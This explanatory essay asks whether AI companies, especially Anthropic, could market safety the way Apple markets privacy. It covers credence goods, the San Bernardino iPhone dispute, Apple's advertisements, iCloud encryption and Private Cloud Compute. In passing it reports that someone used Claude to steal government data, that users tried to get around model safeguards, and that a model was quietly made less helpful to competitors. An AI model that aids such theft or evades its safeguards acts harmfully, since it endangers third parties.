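# Apple's privacy branding as an analogy for safety branding in AI

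## What is Apple's privacy branding, and why compare it with AI safety?

For more than a decade, Apple has presented privacy as a reason to buy its phones, computers and services. This branding is worth comparing with AI safety because, if customers reward Apple for handling their data carefully, they might also reward an AI company that is more careful than its rivals about the dangers of its technology. That company would then have a commercial reason to be safe, in addition to any legal or moral one. Whether it is reasonable to expect this depends on how Apple's strategy works and how closely safety resembles privacy as a selling point.

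### What Apple promises

On its website, Apple describes privacy as "a fundamental human right" and one of its core values. It makes a more technical promise about Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. The device handles many requests itself, so the data need not leave it, and Apple tells users that nobody else can access their data, "not even Apple". This is stronger than a promise to behave well, because a company cannot change its mind about how to use data it never receives.

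Customers still have to take much of this on trust. Some Apple employees handle personal data, and Apple says its own Privacy Compliance Audit & Verification team audits them.

Apple can make such promises because most of its revenue comes from devices, above all the iPhone, and from services such as apps, storage and subscriptions. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from targeted advertising. They give people free products, learn what they can about each person, and charge advertisers for reaching the people most likely to respond. That business depends on personal data, so a promise to collect less of it cuts revenue. Apple gives up far less revenue by making the same promise, since the customer has already paid for the phone. Apple sells some advertising too, so the difference is one of degree.

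### Qualities that buyers cannot see

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) separated search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, such as the colour of a coat, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only through use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge well even after using the product. Car repair is a common example. A driver who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car now runs, but not whether the old gearbox needed replacing, and the mechanic who made the diagnosis profits from the replacement.

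Privacy is mostly a credence quality. Users can see parts of it, such as the settings on a phone or the box that asks whether an app may use the camera, but they can't see what happens to their data afterwards. A user whose details turn up in a scam message years later will rarely be able to work out which company they came from, and a user who never suffers any harm can't tell whether their data was well protected or they were just lucky.

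George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why this matters, using the example of used cars. Suppose that cars are worth between nothing and $10,000 to their owners, with values evenly spread across that range, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but only the owners know how good their cars are. At a price of $10,000, all the owners would sell, and the average car would be worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer. Buyers who understand this will pay no more than $7,500. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them. The average remaining car is worth $3,750 to its owner and $5,625 to a buyer, so the price has to drop again, and more owners of good cars decide not to sell. Each round cuts the price by a quarter until hardly any cars are sold, although plenty of buyers would have paid for a good car if they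 could have recognised one.

The same logic applies to any company that sells careful data handling. Handling data carefully costs money, but if buyers cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, they will not pay a price premium (an extra amount for a quality they believe the product has), and the careful company gets no return on the expense.

Most real markets do not collapse like this, and Akerlof named some of the institutions that prevent it, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand lets buyers retaliate, since a customer who feels cheated over one product can avoid the company's other products. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives a more general answer, the costly signal. This is an action that shows quality because a seller without that quality would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose a two-year guarantee lets a car dealer charge $1,000 more.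 A dealer in sound cars expects to spend $300 on repairs under the guarantee and gain $700, while a dealer in bad cars expects to spend $2,500 and lose $1,500. Only the dealer in sound cars offers the guarantee, so buyers can infer quality from the offer.

Apple's position fits Spence's condition fairly well, because giving up data costs Apple little revenue but would ruin a company that depends on targeted advertising. However, the car guarantee works because everybody can see a breakdown, while most misuse of data goes unseen. A company could therefore promise privacy, quietly break the promise and keep the extra money for years.

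### Two kinds of AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or loss of human control. The most important question for marketing safety is who would suffer that harm.

Safety for the customer includes reliable behaviour, such as an AI agent not deleting the wrong files, and protection of the customer's data. Safety for others protects people who are not party to the sale, for instance by stopping a model from helping someone build a weapon, or by keeping a very capable system under human control. The two overlap, since a model that deceives people endangers both its user and everyone else. They can also conflict when the user wants to do harm, because making the model safer for others makes it less useful to that user. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* includes a case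 in which cybersecurity researchers reported that someone had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to steal data from the Mexican government.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is therefore left out of the price. Safety for others is largely an externality, while ordinary privacy is much less of one. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* argues that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" and that without regulation, companies cut corners and push the risks onto society. It still encourages people to found safety businesses, arguing that there is little reason to think profitable ones are impossible. Both claims can be true if the profitable businesses mostly sell safety that protects the customer.

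### Who sells AI as the safer choice

Anthropic is the main example of safety branding in AI. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes it as "an AI safety and research company" that builds "safer systems". In May 2025 it put up billboards around San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026) said that the company's valuation depends on its brand as the "safe" alternative. In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever named his next company Safe Superintelligence, but it launched without a product to sell. OpenAI and Google also publish safety research and policies, but they don't make safety the main reason to choose them.

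People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about how far it deserves its reputation for safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he calls the company "frustrating". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on everyday harms such as chatbot errors, and she describes its safety marketing as a "veneer". If specialists cannot agree, an ordinary customer has little chance of judging, as one would expect of a credence quality.

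Some observers have looked for costly signals of credibility. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and offered the job to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach interprets the refusal as the most expensive credibility signal Amodei could have sent. The refusal was expensive, but a founder who expected his own company to do better would also have refused, so it isn't evidence of caution rather than ambition. It also gives customers no information about how Claude behaves.

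### Who has compared an AI company with Apple

Few serious writers have made the comparison. Those who have are mostly journalists and newsletter authors. Nearly all of them compare Apple with Anthropic, and they seldom cite privacy as the similarity.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes the most developed version of the comparison in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). In June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos as too dangerous to make public, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model with added safeguards. Under the terms of the release, Anthropic would keep all user data for 30 days, which it said was to catch people trying to get around the safeguards. It would also quietly make Fable worse at helping anyone build a competing frontier model, a restriction it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon replaced the hidden restriction with an open one. Thompson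 observed that such measures suit Anthropic's business, that Anthropic justifies them on safety grounds, and that it sincerely believes the justification. He wrote that "the closest analogy is probably Apple" for this match between belief and profit. Apple, he wrote, has always described its self-serving decisions as good for users, and often they were.

Thompson uses Apple to argue that a safety story is commercially powerful because employees and leaders who believe it act on it without hesitation. He does not claim that customers pay extra for safety, and later events suggest that they may resist some safety measures. Anthropic had defended its data retention policy as a safety measure, but customers saw it as a loss of privacy. Anthropic backed away from the policy with a later model, Fable 5.1. Stratechery, Thompson's newsletter, attributed the change to the need to make money while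 OpenAI was competing hard.

Thompson also says the analogy is limited because people can opt out of a smartphone but not of a superintelligence that rivals the power of states. John Gruber, who has written about Apple for many years, expanded on this point the same day. Gruber (2026) wrote that too much conviction at Apple leads to something silly like a $20,000 gold watch, whereas a company that trusts only its own people to control a godlike machine is "something else entirely". Gruber doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. His objection to the comparison concerns the stakes, so it leaves open whether privacy and safety branding work the same way commercially.

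Other writers have compared Apple's and Anthropic's disputes with the United States government. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI break into an iPhone from the San Bernardino terrorism case. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* said the new case "echoes" the old one, and the National Law Review placed both in a line of disputes over whether officials may override engineers' judgment about protective features. Big Technology's *Dario’s Choice and Anthropic’s Future* comes closest to a claim about branding, crediting the FBI fight with helping to cement Apple's reputation for privacy and with building customer trust that long outlasted the case. It asks whether Anthropic's feud is similar or "something different altogether".

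One large difference is that Apple was protecting its own customers from the government, while Anthropic's customer was the government, and its limits protected other people whom the government might watch or target. Anthropic did gain good publicity from its stand, but Axios said this was particularly among technical talent, and a reputation that attracts engineers may not attract buyers.

The rest of the comparisons concern marketing or products. Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University, likened Anthropic's 2026 Super Bowl advertisement to Apple's "1984" spot because both set a challenger against a market leader (Fortune, 2026). *Human proof messaging*, from the small newsletter RP Weekly, suggested that Anthropic "might" be the next Apple because it advertises values rather than features. Miessler (2025), in *Anthropic's Vision Advantage is a Lot Like Apple's from the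 2010s*, praised the way the parts of the coding tool Claude Code work together, and his argument does not involve safety.

That Super Bowl advertisement accompanied the closest thing to Apple's privacy pitch that an AI company has yet made, Anthropic's pledge to keep advertising out of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that such pledges could become the key difference between AI brands. Anthropic pointed out that people tell chatbots very personal things, and that its revenue comes from business contracts and subscriptions. The Star's *Anthropic mocks ChatGPT ads in Super Bowl spot* (2026) reported that the company also reserved the right to reconsider. The reasoning is almost the same as Apple's, in that a company that does not depend on advertising promises not to exploit its users' data. But this kind of safety protects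 the customer and does not address weapons or loss of control.

It is unclear whether safety has much to do with Anthropic's sales. The Sociology of Business, a newsletter about brands, holds that trust in Anthropic carries a premium with researchers, governments and corporate clients. The financial writer Byrne Hobart (2026) argues instead, in *Understanding Anthropic*, that AI companies' brands tend to depend on who has the best model or the cheapest adequate one, and that Anthropic built its brand by winning over software engineers, the earliest adopters. Anthropic's revenue reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after Claude Code became popular. If Hobart is right, Anthropic's success is not evidence that safety attracts customers, because the best coding tool would have sold anyway.

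### Three tests for the comparison

None of these writers settles whether an AI company could do with safety what Apple has done with privacy. The comparison has to pass three tests to show that one could.

1. **Buyers must value the quality.** They have to want it enough to pay a price premium or to change supplier. Approval in a survey is not enough, and for AI the answer may differ between safety for the customer and safety for others.
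2. **Buyers must be able to check it, or rely on someone who can.** Otherwise a careless company can make the same claims at no cost. The forum post *Beware safety-washing* warns of this by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies mislead people about how kind their products are to the environment.
3. **The seller must be able to make rivals bear costs.** Apple did this in 2021 with App Tracking Transparency, which obliges other companies' apps to ask permission before they track a user. A company with that kind of power can profit from a quality even if few buyers would pay extra for it.

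## How did Apple turn privacy into a selling point?

Apple's privacy message developed over about sixteen years. The company's leaders first spoke about asking users' permission, and later about Apple's business model and encryption that Apple itself could not undo. Large consumer advertisements followed from 2019.

### Jobs on consent, Cook on the business model

At the D8 technology conference in June 2010, the journalist Walt Mossberg asked Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, about privacy. *Steve Jobs Talked About the Importance of Privacy* (Reisinger, 2018) notes that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was in the audience. Jobs answered that privacy means people know what they are signing up for, "in plain English, and repeatedly". He said companies should ask users every time, until the users tell them to stop. In the transcript that Gruber posted, Jobs also said that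 some people want to share more data than others.

Jobs defined privacy as consent, so a company could meet his standard and still collect a great deal of data, provided it asked clearly. Slashdot's *Steve Jobs Tried To Warn Mark Zuckerberg About Privacy In 2010* includes an example he gave from the iPhone. Apple did not trust app developers to warn people that an app was tracking their location, so it made the phone display the warning. Such prompts are among the few parts of privacy that users can see, and eleven years later Apple built an advertisement around one.

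Jobs was answering a question, but his successor, Tim Cook, was plainly using privacy to sell Apple's products. Cook published an open letter on privacy in September 2014, an awkward time for Apple. Hackers had just stolen intimate photographs of dozens of celebrities from iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Rayman (2014) pointed out in *Apple* that the company had also just announced a smartwatch and was entering health tracking and mobile payments, all of which require customers to share sensitive information.

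Cook (2014) wrote in a letter that people had begun to realise that "when an online service is free, you're not the customer. You're the product." He called Apple's own model "very straightforward" because the company sold products and did not build profiles from people's email or browsing to sell to advertisers. He admitted to one exception, a small advertising network called iAd, and said it received no data from services such as Maps, Siri or iMessage. The letter did not name a competitor, but Fortune (2015) described the passage as an attack on Google's business model "in everything but name".

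This was a better sales argument than Jobs's, because Google could not copy it as easily as it could copy a consent prompt.

At the same time, Apple said that under iOS 8, the new version of the iPhone's operating system, the user's passcode protected the data on the phone and "unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode". Apple would therefore be unable to extract data from a locked phone, even if the police had a warrant. The claim did not cover data stored in iCloud. Seventeen months later, the US government quoted the claim against Apple in court.

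### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people and injured 22 at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police that day. The FBI found an iPhone 5c that belonged to Farook's employer, the county's public health department, which agreed to a search. Investigators had obtained the phone's iCloud backups, but these stopped on 19 October, more than six weeks before the attack.

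The FBI could not safely guess the phone's numeric passcode. If Farook had turned on auto-erase, ten wrong guesses would permanently destroy the key to the data. The iPhone also imposes growing delays after wrong guesses, and somebody has to type each guess by hand. Copying the data to a faster computer would not have helped, because the encryption depends partly on a code built into the phone's chip. The phone needs about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so without auto-erase, the delays and manual entry, a computer connected to it could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

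The FBI therefore wanted Apple to remove the obstacles. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered the company to give "reasonable technical assistance". Apple would have to write a special version of iOS that disabled auto-erase, removed the delays and accepted passcode guesses electronically. The FBI could not do this alone because an iPhone accepts system software only with Apple's digital signature. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective. According to Arlington Cardinal's *Apple Writes Open Letter to Customers About Encryption, iPhone and Security*, Apple had five business days to object that the work was "unreasonably burdensome".

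Apple objected publicly the same day. In Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Cook wrote that the company had already handed over the data it held and made its engineers available to advise the FBI, but that the government was now asking for "something we consider too dangerous to create". He compared the software to a master key, since anyone who obtained it could use it on other iPhones. He also argued that if a court could make Apple write this software, it could later make Apple write software to intercept messages or switch on a phone's microphone.

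Three days later, the US Department of Justice asked the court to enforce the order. *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) stressed that the order concerned a single phone and that Apple could keep the software in its own custody. Apple had obeyed many similar orders for phones with older versions of iOS. The department argued that Apple was now refusing out of concern for its business model and its "public brand marketing strategy". As evidence, it cited Apple's 2014 boast about its competitors and noted that Apple now conceded it could do what the court had ordered.

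Apple's marketing had a real gap. Apple could not read a locked iPhone, but it could make one much easier to break into, and customers could not have learned this from the 2014 claim. Apple had a stronger argument about precedent. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said that his office alone held about 175 Apple devices it could not open. On 29 February, James Orenstein, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, ruled in a separate drugs case that the All Writs Act did not allow the government to force Apple to unlock a phone.

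The San Bernardino case never produced a ruling on that question. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it a possible way to unlock the phone. A week later it told the court it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help, and the judge withdrew the order. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not exhausted its other options before going to court. In 2021 the Washington Post identified the outside party as Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm.

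### What the polls showed

In most polls, more people opposed Apple's position than supported it. The best documented is Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple in Dispute Over Unlocking* (2016), which surveyed 1,002 adults by telephone from 18 to 21 February. It found that 51% thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Among the 333 iPhone owners in the sample, the split was 47% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance in a group that small. Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016) found 50% of likely voters against Apple's decision and 36% in favour. A Morning Consult poll, covered in Fox News' *Americans are siding with the FBI in iPhone battle with Apple* (2016), found that 51% of registered voters wanted Apple to unlock the phone.

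A Reuters/Ipsos poll leaned toward Apple instead. According to the version of the story in Lincoln Daily News, 46% of respondents agreed with Apple, including 54% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Pew gave people one argument from each side. Reuters/Ipsos told them of Apple's worry that helping once would lead to further demands and help hackers, and Techdirt's *The Way You Ask The Questions Matters* (2016) complained that the question left out the FBI's reasons. Pew's question was also flawed, because it asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone when, as WGBH (2016) pointed out, the court had ordered Apple to help the FBI get around the auto-erase function.

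Many people seem to have had no firm opinion until a pollster gave them reasons to weigh. They were more willing to suspect the government in general. The Daily Dot reported that 55% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll expected the government to use the case as a precedent to "spy on iPhone users", while 28% did not. This suspicion suited Apple's argument, which was about what the government would ask for next.

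### Was the refusal a costly signal?

Apple's refusal carried the kind of risk expected of a costly signal. The company was defying a court order in a terrorism case, most polls were against it, and Donald Trump, then the front-runner for the Republican presidential nomination, called for a boycott. Apple could not have known in February that the FBI would find another way into the phone. It might have lost in court or provoked Congress into passing a law against it.

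As the Justice Department's accusation suggests, Apple's refusal is weak evidence of principle. By 2016 Apple had already told customers that it could not get past their passcodes, so giving in would also have damaged its reputation, and a company that cared only about its brand might have refused too. But customers may not need Apple to act on principle. If a company has advertised a promise so widely that breaking it would be expensive, customers have some reason to rely on the promise whatever the company's motives.

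Some evidence also suggests that Apple did not seek the publicity. In *Tim Cook: A Message to Our Customers* (2016), a discussion on a security forum, one member quoted a New York Times report based on anonymous sources. According to the report, Apple had asked the FBI to make its application under seal, but the government made it public. A secret fight would have earned Apple no goodwill from customers. However, secrecy would also have let Apple give in without customers knowing, so the request does not settle the matter.

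Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock a phone was a fairly good signal that it would resist governments that wanted it to weaken its security. The refusal did little to separate Apple from its rivals on protecting personal data from commercial use, which is the kind of privacy Apple advertises most. Google, Facebook and Microsoft all backed Apple in court filings in March 2016. They could do so because keeping the FBI out of a phone does not cost an advertising company any revenue.

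### Brussels, 2018

Cook returned to the subject of commercial data in a speech to privacy regulators in Brussels on 24 October 2018 (full text in Cook 2018, *Address at the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners*). The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had taken effect five months earlier. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, broke that same year. Cook told the regulators that a "data industrial complex" was turning people's own information against them "with military efficiency".

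Cook also said that Apple was "in full support" of a comprehensive US federal privacy law. Pfeifle reported in *Apple CEO Cook* that the audience of roughly 1,000 applauded loudly. Apple had little to lose by supporting the law, since strict rules on data would hurt advertising companies more. In 2014 Cook had presented his competitors' business model as a bad deal for customers, but in Brussels he described it as a danger to society.

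### The advertisements

In January 2019, Apple had no stand at CES, the consumer electronics trade fair in Las Vegas, but it covered the side of a hotel near the convention centre with the words "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone," a play on the city's slogan. The billboard didn't name a threat, although Google and Amazon were at the fair promoting voice assistants that send people's speech to company servers. It also presented the phone itself as the remedy, rather than any particular feature. The promise was too broad to be literally true, because iPhone apps send data elsewhere all the time.

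Apple introduced the slogan "Privacy. That's iPhone." in March 2019 with a film of people guarding their privacy in everyday life, with closed doors and keep-out signs. The film ended by suggesting that anyone who cares about privacy should want it from their phone too. It presented the iPhone as a whole as the remedy and did not specify who might intrude. A 2020 film, "Over Sharing", came closer to the real problem by showing people shouting private details, such as card numbers, at strangers, but Apple still did not identify who was collecting such data.

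**"Tracked" (May 2021).** A man buys a coffee, and the barista follows him out of the shop and into a taxi, telling others about him. More people join at each stop until a crowd has followed him home. This time the threat and the remedy are both specific. The crowd represents apps and the companies they share data with. When the man's iPhone asks whether an app may track him, he taps "Ask App Not to Track", and the crowd vanishes in puffs of dust. Apple had begun enforcing App Tracking Transparency, the rule that requires this prompt, only weeks earlier.

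In **"Data Auction"** (May 2022), a young woman called Ellie walks into an auction room and discovers that the lots are her emails, purchases, location data and late-night messaging habits. The villains this time are data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Ellie makes the room disappear with two controls: the tracking prompt again, and Mail Privacy Protection, which stops senders from learning whether and when she opened their emails.

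In Apple's ad "Flock" (July 2024), "unsettling mechanical birds with cameras for heads" (AppleInsider, 2026) spy on people browsing the web on their phones. The birds explode when somebody opens Safari, Apple's browser, so the remedy is to switch browsers rather than change a setting. The Nightly's *Apple warns iPhone users* suggested that the title was a jab at Google, which had used the name FLoC for a plan to replace the cookies that advertisers rely on.

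Apple continued to attack Google's Chrome browser. In September 2025, it urged people to "switch to a browser that truly protects your privacy", according to Red Hot Cyber's *Apple attacks Google Chrome* (2025).

Apple's ad "Safari helps block data trackers" (June 2026) shows trackers as people in chrome-coloured suits. MacRumors' *Apple's New Ad Pitches Safari as a More Private Alternative to Chrome* (2026) described them following users of rival phones and sometimes sitting on their shoulders to see the screen. In the last scene, three trackers close in on a young woman, who opens Safari, and they burst into what iClarified called "confetti-like pieces". The ad closes with the lines "Keep data trackers off your back" and "Safari. A browser that's actually private." To support the claim, Apple pointed out that Safari blocks third-party cookies, the small files that let an outside company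 recognise the same browser on many websites, and hides the user's internet address from known trackers. MacDailyNews' *Poof! goes privacy-trampling Chrome in Apple’s new ad* (2026), from a site that strongly favours Apple, stressed that people get most of these protections without hunting through settings.

**"Switch to Safari" (October 2026).** The most recent campaign has two short films and a web page. One film presents Chrome as a tracking threat and Safari's Intelligent Tracking Prevention as the remedy. Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Switch to Safari»*, wrote that it recalls "Get a Mac", Apple's series from the 2000s in which two actors played a Mac and a PC. The other film is about hiding distractions on web pages, not privacy. The web page also promises up to five more hours of video streaming on a Mac and up to 35% faster loading of frequently visited sites. Lilly (2026), in *Apple Slams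 Chrome Privacy And Battery Life In Spicy Switch To Safari*, found in the small print that the speed claim is based on a test on saved copies of 12 popular websites. Users can notice longer battery life but not the absence of a tracker, so Apple may have concluded that privacy alone will not persuade enough people to change browser.

### How the advertisements work

The films from 2021 onwards share a method, and its first step is to make tracking visible by showing it as people watching. Hardly anyone has seen a data broker at work, but most people can imagine a stranger reading over their shoulder. This partly solves Apple's problem of selling a quality that buyers cannot observe. It also distorts how tracking works, because most of it is automated.

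The culprits in the films are also always someone other than Apple. At first they were apps and data brokers in general, and more recently they have been thinly disguised versions of Chrome. The films never mention Apple's own handling of data. They also leave out governments, although the San Bernardino dispute had made Apple famous for resisting one. The public was divided over that dispute in 2016, which makes advertisers a safer villain than the FBI.

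Finally, the film shows viewers a simple control. One tap makes the strangers disappear, so the film ends with relief and a reason to own an iPhone. In real life, a user who refuses tracking sees only the prompt close and has to trust that something changed. Safari's Privacy Report lists the trackers it has blocked, but Apple produces the report, so it isn't an independent check.

Apple's method also depends on showing the viewer as the victim. An AI company could easily do the same to advertise safety for the customer, for example with a film in which a rival's agent deletes somebody's files. Safety for others would be harder to advertise this way, because the victims are strangers and the customer has no button to press to protect them.

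### Did the campaigns change opinion?

The 2016 polls cannot show what effect the advertisements had. Each poll measured opinion on one legal dispute at a single moment, three years before the Las Vegas billboard. To isolate the advertisements' effect, a researcher would have to compare people who had seen them with similar people who had not, or survey the same people before and after a campaign.

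Market share is a poor measure of the advertising's effect. TechSpot's *Apple wants Chrome users to switch to Safari* reported that, at the time of the October 2026 campaign, StatCounter put Chrome at 66.36% of browser use and Safari at 18.27%. Chrome is still far ahead after years of advertising against it. But Safari runs only on Apple's devices, where it is the default, so its share depends heavily on how many people own an iPhone or a Mac. We also can't tell from these figures what Safari's share would have been without the films.

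Most surveys during Apple's fight with the FBI found more people against Apple than for it, which complicates the popular account that the fight cemented Apple's reputation for privacy. If the dispute did build that reputation, it probably did so among the large minority who already agreed with Apple, or after the case ended, when people remembered Apple's refusal better than the attack.

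## What makes a privacy promise believable?

Apple's customers cannot see what happens to their data, so they have to decide whether to believe the company. They have more reason to believe it when it has designed a product so that it cannot read their data than when it holds data it could read and promises not to misuse it.

A tenant has to trust a landlord who keeps a spare key and promises never to use it. If the landlord hands over the only key, the tenant needs to trust him much less, though he could still change the lock one day. Apple's technical protections similarly depend mostly on who holds the encryption keys and whether anyone would notice if Apple changed the system.

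### Who holds the keys?

On-device processing keeps data on the phone, so attackers can't steal it from a central store. Researchers can also buy an iPhone and examine its hardware and software. But on-device processing doesn't stop someone who has the phone and its passcode, or protect data that apps send elsewhere and copies that the phone uploads to iCloud. Apple also writes the phone's software, which is why the FBI could ask it in 2016 to write a weaker version.

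Whether Apple can read data stored in iCloud depends on who holds the encryption keys. By default, Apple keeps the keys to most of a customer's files in its own data centres. It can therefore restore the photo library of somebody who has forgotten a password, and can also read the photos if a court orders it to. With end-to-end encryption, only the customer's devices hold the keys, so Apple cannot read the data or restore it for a customer who loses every means of recovery.

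Apple's *iCloud data security overview* lists 15 categories of data that are end-to-end encrypted for all users. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting Apple introduced with iOS 16.2, adds 10 more.

| Data in iCloud | Who holds the keys by default | Who holds them with Advanced Data Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 categories, including passwords, health data, payment details and Messages | The user's devices | The user's devices |
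| 10 categories, including device backups, photos, notes and iCloud Drive files | Apple | The user's devices |
| Mail, contacts and calendars | Apple | Apple |

Apple counts Messages among the 15 protected categories, but with a large exception. If a customer uses iCloud Backup with the default setting, the backup contains a copy of the key to the messages. Apple holds the key to the backup, so it can read the messages.

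Advanced Data Protection also has gaps. It does not cover mail, contacts and calendars, because they have to work with other companies' systems. Apple keeps the keys to some metadata, including the serial number of a backed-up phone, the list of apps in the backup, and whether the user has hidden a photo. It also keeps checksums, short codes calculated from the contents of a file, which it uses to avoid storing duplicates. Identical files produce identical checksums, so somebody with the checksums and a copy of a file could test whether an account contains it. Shared files keep end-to-end encryption only if everyone sharing them has turned the setting on, and some kinds of sharing do not support it.

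For photographs, notes and backups, Apple's "not even Apple" is therefore true only of customers who have found the setting and switched it on.

### Private Cloud Compute

End-to-end encryption works for storage because a server can store data without decrypting it. But an AI model has to read a request to answer it, and the largest models do not fit on a phone. In theory a server could compute on data while it stayed encrypted, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security firm, concluded that this technique could not yet handle large language models. Apple's servers would therefore need access to the unencrypted request.

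Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the system. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. Technology must enforce the guarantees, so that they do not depend on staff following a policy. No engineer may have special access that bypasses them, even during an emergency repair. An attacker must not be able to target one user without attacking the whole system. Outside researchers must be able to verify the guarantees and confirm that the servers run the software they inspected.

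A request goes through these steps:

1. **The phone prepares the request.** It includes the prompt and the name of the model it needs. The routing information leaves out anything that identifies the user, and a single-use credential proves that the request is valid without revealing who sent it. A relay that another company runs hides the phone's internet address.
2. **A load balancer, which shares out work between servers, offers the phone a small group of them.** It does not know who is asking, so it cannot steer a chosen person's request to a server that an attacker controls.
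3. **The phone checks the servers.** Each one presents a certificate and a signed measurement of its software, which works like a fingerprint. The phone looks for the same fingerprint in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove one without detection. If a server's fingerprint isn't there, the phone sends it nothing.
4. **The phone encrypts the request** so that only the servers it has approved can open it.
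5. **A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.** The server has no remote login and no general-purpose logging. Only certain measurements, which Apple has specified in advance, can leave it.
6. **The server deletes the request and the answer.** As a further precaution, it periodically recycles the memory it used. Every restart also destroys the key to its disk, so nothing left there is readable.
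7. **Apple publishes the software** within 90 days of logging its fingerprint, or sooner if a relevant update comes out.

With an ordinary cloud service, outsiders cannot test a company's claim that it does not keep users' requests. The company itself may not know whether the claim is true, because an engineer fixing a fault could record thousands of requests by accident. Under Apple's design, the customer's phone sends requests only to servers whose software is on the public record.

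But the phone checks only that the software's fingerprint is on the log. It cannot verify that anyone has examined the software, and researchers may have to wait up to three months to do so. Apple could run a bad release in the meantime, but it could not hide this later, so the log deters bad releases more than it prevents them.

Researchers can download every version of the software Apple uses, run it in a simulated server on a Mac, read part of the source code and collect rewards for the flaws they find. But they have to take the hardware largely on trust. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and that an outside observer monitors the checks on arrival at the data centre. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over server setup. Researchers cannot repeat either check remotely. Customers must also trust the phone's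 software, which Apple writes too, to carry out step 3 properly.

The system has had at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a weakness in the program that sets up a server as it starts, which an attacker could have used to get past the privacy guarantees. Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000. A guarantee that technology enforces is evidently only as good as the code. However, the researcher found the flaw with tools that Apple provides for outsiders, which nobody could have done with a closed service. Trail of Bits had called the design "exceptional" at its launch, and the episode is compatible with that judgement.

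Customers now have to trust more companies. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the most demanding requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple said that the five requirements still applied, that its devices would trust only software it had approved, and that it would keep a tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. It also said that the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period, so the first users did not have all of them. In July, Apple added a pop-up for features that send data to Google Cloud (Christoffel, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, 2026). The pop-up fits Jobs's 2010 definition of privacy, in which the company tells people what they are signing up for.

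### Labels that developers write themselves

The privacy labels in Apple's App Store are a much weaker assurance, because developers fill them in and Apple states that it has not verified the answers. Since December 2020, Apple has required a label, modelled on food nutrition labels, for every new or updated app. The developer states whether the app collects data to track the user, data linked to the user's identity, data not linked to it, or no data, and lists the types of data and the purposes. "Collecting" means sending data off the device in a way that gives the developer or its partners access for an extended period.

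Customers may not realise this. Apple based its label on an earlier one designed by researchers, who warned that users would assume somebody was checking the information.

The best evidence on the labels' accuracy comes from running the apps and recording what they transmit. For *Lalaine* (2022), Xiao, Li and colleagues collected 366,685 iPhone apps and selected 6,332 to run on modified phones. Software tapped and swiped through each app for three minutes while the researchers recorded its traffic. Of the 5,102 apps that ran successfully, 3,423 (67%) did not properly disclose their data practices on their labels. Of these, 3,281 sent at least one kind of data that the label omitted, and 1,628 gave the wrong purpose for collecting data.

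That 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store, because the researchers deliberately chose apps that used sensitive functions of the phone or whose labels already disagreed with their privacy policies. But their tool also missed many mismatches. To test it, four students explored 81 randomly chosen apps by hand. About 89% of the mismatches the tool reported were real, but it found only 61% of those that existed, mainly because an automatic run cannot reach every screen or get past a login. The students found mismatches in 64 of the 81 apps.

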